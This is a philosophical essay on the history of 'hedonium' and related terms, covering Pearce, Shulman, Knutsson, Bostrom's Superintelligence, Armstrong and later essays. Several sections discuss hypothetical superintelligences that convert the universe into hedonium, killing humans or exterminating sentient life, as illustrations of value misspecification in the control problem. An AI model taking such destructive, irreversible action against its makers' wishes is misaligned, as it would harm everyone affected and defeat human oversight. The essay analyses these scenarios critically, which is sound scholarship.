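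That last point is close to Pearce's reason for delay. He says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and uniform pleasure carries no information. Orgasmic pleasure lacks what philosophers call an "intentional object", meaning that it isn't about anything. Beings in that state could not look after a planet, let alone design probes, whereas beings whose happiness rises and falls could do both indefinitely.

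For the longer run, Pearce offers a compromise in which the shockwave could start outside the biosphere and convert everything except a small island, or archipelago, of minds living on gradients of bliss. He finds this inelegant but practical. Most people would probably not mind if an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon became utilitronium.

For the classical utilitarian, this is an excellent deal. Sparing the whole Solar System would leave out less than one part in ten billion of the Galaxy's mass, so the deal would be worth taking if it raised the odds of success by even that proportion. It is less clear that the other side would be indifferent. Losing one Moon rock would not harm them, but the compromise takes every other galaxy, and people who hope their descendants will settle some of those have a reason to object.

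### An implication of somebody else's theory

Pearce is a negative utilitarian. In the 2025 interview he says he learned from Wikipedia that he is a "lexical" one, meaning that he counts happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He dislikes discussing negative utilitarianism because the conversation soon turns to the benevolent world-destroyer, who ends all suffering by ending all life. Pearce thinks non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it, but he says that the world has no off switch and that he is not plotting Armageddon.

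Pearce replies that classical utilitarianism is the more dangerous theory in the long run. Once biotechnology has removed suffering, a negative utilitarian has done everything morality demands, and a blissful civilisation can carry on as it likes. A classical utilitarian would have to destroy that civilisation, because the same matter could hold more pleasure as utilitronium. Pearce made this argument in the 2012 chapter and in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce 2013). In 2025 he still considered it an advantage of his own theory that it doesn't oblige a superintelligence to launch a utilitronium shockwave.

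Pearce is right that classical utilitarianism is the more dangerous theory once suffering has been abolished. Until then, negative utilitarianism is more dangerous, because it gives people a motive to end everything. Classical utilitarians have an immense reason to keep civilisation going, since only a civilisation can build the probes. The 2012 chapter warns that compassionate negative utilitarians who know about bioweapons or AI might take direct action. Pearce's answer for the present is that human extinction would leave wild animals suffering, with no one able to help them. That is a good reply to someone who wants to kill only humans, but a weaker one to someone who could sterilise the planet.

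Negative utilitarians might also have to send out probes, because they have a duty to stop any suffering on other planets. Pearce writes of humanity's successors taking charge of everything within our cosmological horizon. Negative utilitarians would not, however, have to convert what they found into utilitronium.

So Pearce is describing what he thinks other people's principles commit them to, though his tone is less clear than his position. He asks whether it is really so outrageous to see the history of life on Earth as stepping stones to cosmic nirvana, and he suggests in the 2012 chapter that an ideal superintelligence might ultimately have to launch the shockwave. A reader who saw only those passages could easily take him for an advocate.

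### A friendly machine that follows instructions

Pearce already discusses AI in the 2012 chapter. He believes that digital computers can never be conscious, a view he admits is not mainstream, and he imagines a powerful machine with no inner life. Its programmers could set it to convert the world into either "utilitronium" or "dolorium", and it would not understand the difference. In the 2025 interview he makes the same remark in nearly the same words, but with "hedonium" in place of "utilitronium".

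"Utilitronium", "hedonium" and "orgasmium" appear together in Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. The passage may be several years older than the book containing the essay, but at least some of the wording is later than the 2012 chapter. The chapter calls Yudkowsky's employer the Singularity Institute, while the essay uses its later name.

In the essay, Pearce asks what a "friendly" AI would be. He objects to defining friendliness as friendliness to humans, and takes it to mean friendliness to everything that can feel. One possibility he lists, both in the essay and in his slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, is a utilitronium shockwave. He says it looks out of place on the list because it would eliminate every existing form of life, but that calling it unfriendly for that reason assumes a superintelligence would share our ideas about personal identity. A machine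 that cared about feelings, and not about who has them, might see nothing wrong with replacing existing life with utilitronium.

Pearce warns that a machine that respected some formal version of an instruction such as "Minimise suffering, maximise happiness!" might draw conclusions that most people, including its programmers, would find repugnant, "at least before their conversion into blissful utilitronium". He suggests possible ways to avoid such conclusions. It might be a mistake to think of utilitronium as uniform, "pure undifferentiated hedonium or 'orgasmium'", or the utilitarian calculation might favour using it, for now, only to power the reward systems of living beings. He expects critics to say that the scenario reduces classical utilitarianism to absurdity, and wonders whether a superintelligence would care what humans find absurd.

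The passage presents one event as both the logical conclusion of an ethical theory and an AI accident. Unlike the machine that makes smiley faces, Pearce's uses a correct concept of happiness, and it applies that concept more thoroughly than its makers ever did. Whether they made a mistake depends on whether they were sincere classical utilitarians. The joke about their conversion into blissful matter doesn't help settle this, because such matter can't approve of anything.

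Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, might avoid the problem by giving an AI no slogan to follow. The AI would instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Pearce replies that this could also lead to hedonium if pleasure is what people are really after underneath their other aims. He quotes a junkie's advice not to try heroin because it is too good, and says that heroin would be about as much fun as aspirin compared with pure hedonium. His argument depends largely on the assumption that people are ultimately after pleasure. But in the 2012 chapter Pearce himself calls the theory that everyone always seeks pleasure "simplistic", and it struggles to explain why some people turn down heroin because they have heard how good it is.

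## Hedonium: from Carl Shulman's 2012 post to Superintelligence and after

How much bliss Pearce's probes could make would depend on how much each joule of energy can produce. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, took up that question in a blog post of 24 March 2012, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012). He imagines computers efficient enough to emulate animal nervous systems with a small fraction of the energy this would take today. He uses "hedonium" for such hardware when it produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" when it produces the most pain.

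Shulman uses H for the units of pleasure (hedons) that the most efficient pleasure hardware produces per joule, and D for the units of pain (dolors) that the most efficient pain hardware produces per joule. Seeing no reason to favour either, Shulman expects by default that H = D. Many people find this hard to believe because the worst pains they can imagine seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Evolution may have made pain the stronger signal because an injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring within seconds, while a single meal or mating rarely improves them as much. Engineers designing hedonium would not be bound by this and might make pleasures far more intense than any animal has felt.

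Shulman also proposes using the two materials to tell traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones, by asking how much hedonium they would want in exchange for putting up with some dolorium. Suppose someone offers to spend x joules on hedonium for every joule spent on dolorium. A person who counts a unit of pain w times as heavily as a unit of pleasure should accept if xH is greater than wD, that is, if

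x > w × D/H.

If H = D, the lowest acceptable x is just above w. A traditional utilitarian, for whom w is 1, accepts any offer better than one to one. Someone who accepts only ten to one or better is negative-leaning.

### Knutsson's reply

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) thinks this test mixes up two disagreements, because people can differ over the trade for ethical reasons or for engineering ones. In the formula, someone who insists on ten to one may believe that pain matters ten times as much as pleasure, or may weigh the two equally and expect dolorium to be ten times as efficient. Philosophers can already separate these views by asking directly how much weight a given quantity of pain has, without bringing in futuristic hardware.

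Knutsson mainly objects that nobody has said what a hedon or a dolor is. He asks readers to imagine comparing "fearons" with "pridons", units of fear and pride, per joule. Before anyone can say which takes less energy to produce, they need to know how much fear equals how much pride. One standard proposal is to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. That might work for moderate pleasures in human subjects, but it is unclear what it means for a fish, let alone for purpose-built hardware. A machine that packed in as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to suffer very badly.

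Shulman had cited evidence including agents' choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson replies that counting neurons helps only if you already have equal amounts of pleasure and pain to count them in, and that Shulman doesn't explain how the choices of existing humans and animals support H = D. Even if the equation is true, it leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for dolorium.

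In *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022), Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering questions the symmetry between the best and worst possible states. On some views, people are mostly trying to get rid of bothersome needs, and there is no pleasure beyond being perfectly content. If so, nothing in the best possible state would match the intensity of the worst.

H = D is a fair guess for someone who knows nothing else, but Knutsson is right that it is a guess about quantities that may not exist. His objection is less of a problem for the concept of hedonium itself, because finding the material with the most pleasure per joule only requires comparing pleasures with each other. Pleasure has to be compared with pain when someone must decide how much dolorium to accept in exchange for hedonium.

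### Did Shulman introduce the word?

According to the entry *Hedonium* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, Shulman introduced the term in the 2012 post. The forum's edit history (EA Forum, 2021) shows that an editor called Pablo created the entry on 12 February 2021, almost nine years after the post. The first version called the post "seminal", but another editor removed the word two months later as an opinion. The entry still credits Shulman with the term, and the only evidence it cites is the post itself.

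The LessWrong redirect of June 2010 shows that Shulman was not the first to use the word "hedonium", but his 2012 post is the earliest dated text found that defines hedonium by its energy efficiency. It is unclear whether the post or Pearce's chapter used "dolorium" first, because both date from 2012.

An earlier use may well have appeared on Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians that was active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s. EA Forum lists Shulman among Felicifia's contributors. No use of "hedonium" there from before June 2010 has turned up, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the surviving copy of the original site is incomplete.

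### Hedonium by mistake

Most people who have come across the word since 2014 probably got it, directly or indirectly, from *Superintelligence*. On page 140, Bostrom defines hedonium as "matter organized in a configuration that is optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience". The definition comes in chapter 9, "The control problem", which considers how to keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. One option is direct specification, where the machine's makers write down the rules or the goal themselves. Bostrom uses hedonism to show how hard this is even with a goal that looks simple.

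An AI with this goal would run digital minds in states of euphoria and look for ways to use fewer resources. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It could model the brain coarsely, without the finer processes inside neurons. It could store the results of repeated computations in a lookup table. Many minds might also share most of their machinery. Each of these measures would free resources for more pleasure, provided that the minds could still feel it.

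The AI uses its own definition of pleasure to check whether pleasure survives. Suppose that real pleasure needs a little memory, which adds one per cent to the resources a mind requires, and that the makers left memory out of the definition. The AI then has reason to remove memory, because it is waste under that definition. Removing it saves the one per cent but eliminates all the pleasure. Bostrom compares the result to a smiley-face sticker copied trillions of times across the galaxies, which recalls Yudkowsky's molecular smileys.

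The loss is total because every copy has the same fault. Suppose the AI takes all four kinds of shortcut, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless. The chance that all four are harmless is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the whole universe feels nothing. A civilisation that made its happiness in many different ways would be very unlikely to lose all of it.

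### Hedonium as the right answer

Hedonium appears again about eighty pages later, where Bostrom discusses telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. He supposes that the AI tries to work out what that is and finds hedonistic utilitarianism to be true. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains are an inefficient way of making pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014).

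A better definition of pleasure would prevent the disaster on page 140, but it would not save the people in this later passage, who die because the AI has understood both pleasure and morality correctly. Its makers asked it to act morally and it did, so this is value misspecification only if they really wanted something else, such as their own survival.

Bostrom suspects that most of us do want something else as well, and suggests a compromise. The AI would convert everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. If the galaxies are about equally useful, the share given up is

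1 / (100,000,000,000 + 1) ≈ 10⁻¹¹,

or a billionth of one per cent. It is like giving up a third of a second in a thousand years. The Milky Way is larger than most galaxies, but even if it were worth a hundred average ones the cost would be only one part in a billion.

Pearce's compromise, with its archipelago of ordinary minds, has much the same structure, but Pearce offers it mainly as practical politics, while Bostrom makes a claim about morality. Bostrom accepts that anyone who prefers the preserve does not put morality absolutely first, but he calls the preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

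Häggström doubts this because the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies should have no bearing on whether it is right. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings when our galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, or 10²¹ for each being in the preserve. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

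Häggström is clearly right under hedonistic utilitarianism, where the amount of pleasure matters and the percentage of the universe devoted to it does not. Bostrom's suggestion makes more sense for someone who is dividing the universe between several things they care about, including morality. They can devote nearly all of it to morality and still keep a galaxy. Whether that gives morality "great weight" depends on whether one looks at how much is devoted to it or how much is withheld. Häggström admits that he shares the preference for the preserve and does not know what he would do if the decision were his.

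Häggström also describes a case in which a machine following hedonistic utilitarianism would make no hedonium. In this case, every possible sentient being would suffer more than it enjoys, and evolution would have led us to overestimate our happiness. The best achievable balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, and the machine would exterminate everything that can feel.

### Could simple bliss mean anything?

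Bostrom's AI strips a mind down to whatever pleasure requires. Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, argued in "Hedonium's semantic problem", a LessWrong post of 9 April 2015, that pleasure requires quite a lot. He began with a deliberately silly design, a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it is ultimately happy. Only the label connects this program with happiness. If English speakers swapped the words "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe the worst possible universe.

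Armstrong wants the program's states to have a meaning that relabelling can't change. If its bliss involves a happy memory, it has to store, retrieve and use memories, so that an observer could recognise memory even if the programmer had named it "spatula". If its bliss involves expecting things to get better, it needs expectations that sometimes come true and sometimes don't. Identical copies of one moment don't meet this condition, because their expectation is either always right or always wrong. By the end, Armstrong has replaced the simple pattern with large numbers of varied agents who explore, interact and happen to be extremely happy. He probably wouldn't object to a universe of such agents, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

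Readers of the post objected that this only limits how densely pleasure can be packed. An animal might be as happy as a person with much less mental activity, and a universe of wireheaded humans would contain real pleasure but few lives worth having. Something uncomfortably like hedonium would still be possible in both cases. Armstrong's examples also involve pleasures that are about something, such as a memory or a hope. A defender of hedonium could point out that other pleasures, such as that of a warm bath, do not obviously have to be about anything.

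The economist Philip Trammell tests a different assumption, that the best use of matter is the most intense bliss. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers self-replicating robots sent out to make hedonium, and supposes that the cost of an experience rises faster and faster as it gets better. The robots would then do better to leave each planet half-finished and move on, filling the universe with mediocre experiences. (The title presumably alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's image of lives with nothing in them but muzak and potatoes.)

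A made-up example shows why. Suppose that making q units of pleasure on a planet takes q² units of resources, and that the robots have 100 units of resources. They can make 10 units of pleasure on one planet, 20 across four planets (5 on each), or 100 across a hundred planets (1 on each). But if reaching each planet takes 4 units of resources, the best plan is to visit about twelve and make roughly 2 units of pleasure on each. If it takes 25, the robots should visit only two and make 5 on each. Trammell similarly adds that when time is limited, spreading out brings diminishing returns, and the robots should improve the planets they have.

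This is an argument against orgasmium more than against hedonium. If mild contentment yields the most pleasure for the resources used, then hedonium is mildly contented. Knutsson makes the related point that Shulman's hardware, which is optimised for total pleasure, need not contain any intense pleasure.

### Building it on purpose

Some recent writers favor creating hedonium. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, an essay that was on LessWrong by April 2026, argues that people should aim advanced AI at packing "positive valence" as densely as possible. Valence here is roughly how much one would like to live a given moment again. The essay attributes most resistance to habit. Someone who has only seen one-dollar bills will choose the bigger pile of money, even when the smaller one is made of hundred-dollar bills. In the same way, people who have usually found variety pleasant come to think they want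 variety itself. The essay says that a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss is better than an ordinary middle-class life of the same length.

The essay tries to prove that variety has no value of its own. It assumes that conscious experiences completely describe any situation, and infers that the situation's value must be the sum of the values of the experiences. This doesn't follow, just as a list of notes completely describes a tune, but nobody can work out how good the tune is by scoring each note separately and adding up the scores. The complete description also includes how varied the experiences are, so a person can value variety without appealing to anything outside it. Ranking moments by which one would rather relive gives only an order, and adding up their values needs the kind of units that Knutsson found missing.

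*Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, an essay that was on the Effective Altruism Forum by 2026, favours making some hedonium but rejects filling the universe with it. Illusionism is the view that experiences are real but lack the private, indescribable nature that many philosophers attribute to them. On this view, pain is a certain kind of physical process, so finding out how to build pleasure is a matter of detailed science. The essay gives illusionism about a 60 per cent chance of being true, and some version of the project about a 75 per cent chance of being worthwhile. It proposes a small research team, partly because the results might help people decide how to treat AI systems that may have feelings.

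The essay acknowledges that neuroscience may be far too primitive for this, and that somebody still has to decide which features of pleasure matter morally. People laugh when they are pleased, for example, but an animal's pleasure presumably counts even if it never laughs. *Superintelligence* raises the same problem on page 140, but much less is at stake here, because a laboratory that gets the definition wrong wastes only its grant money.

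Other recent uses are more detached. Pearce's 2025 interview uses hedonium to illustrate what an unfeeling machine would fail to understand, and the July 2025 version of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry defines the word without recommending that hedonium be made. The entry cites page 140 but refers to an arrangement of "the universe's resources", whereas Bostrom refers to matter. Taken literally, the entry's wording would rule out the laboratory sample proposed in the illusionist essay.

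### Why "hedonium" replaced "orgasmium"

LessWrong commenters were still arguing about "orgasmium" in January 2013, ten months after Shulman's post. The forum later renamed its entry "Hedonium". "Hedonium" also partly replaced "utilitronium". When the website Qualia Computing carried Pearce's essay on shockwaves in March 2019, the text used "utilitronium", but a picture caption contained a question about a "Hedonium Universe".

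No source found explains the change to "hedonium", so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely cause is Bostrom's book, which reached far more readers than any mailing list or wiki. The Effective Altruism Forum took its definition from the book, and Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* includes the same passage, which suggests that ordinary readers noticed it. The sound of the words may also have mattered. "Hedonium" brings to mind hedonism, the theory under discussion, while "orgasmium" brings to mind sex and is hard to say seriously in a seminar. Shulman's post also paired "hedonium" with an opposite, "dolorium", which is useful for weighing pleasure against pain.
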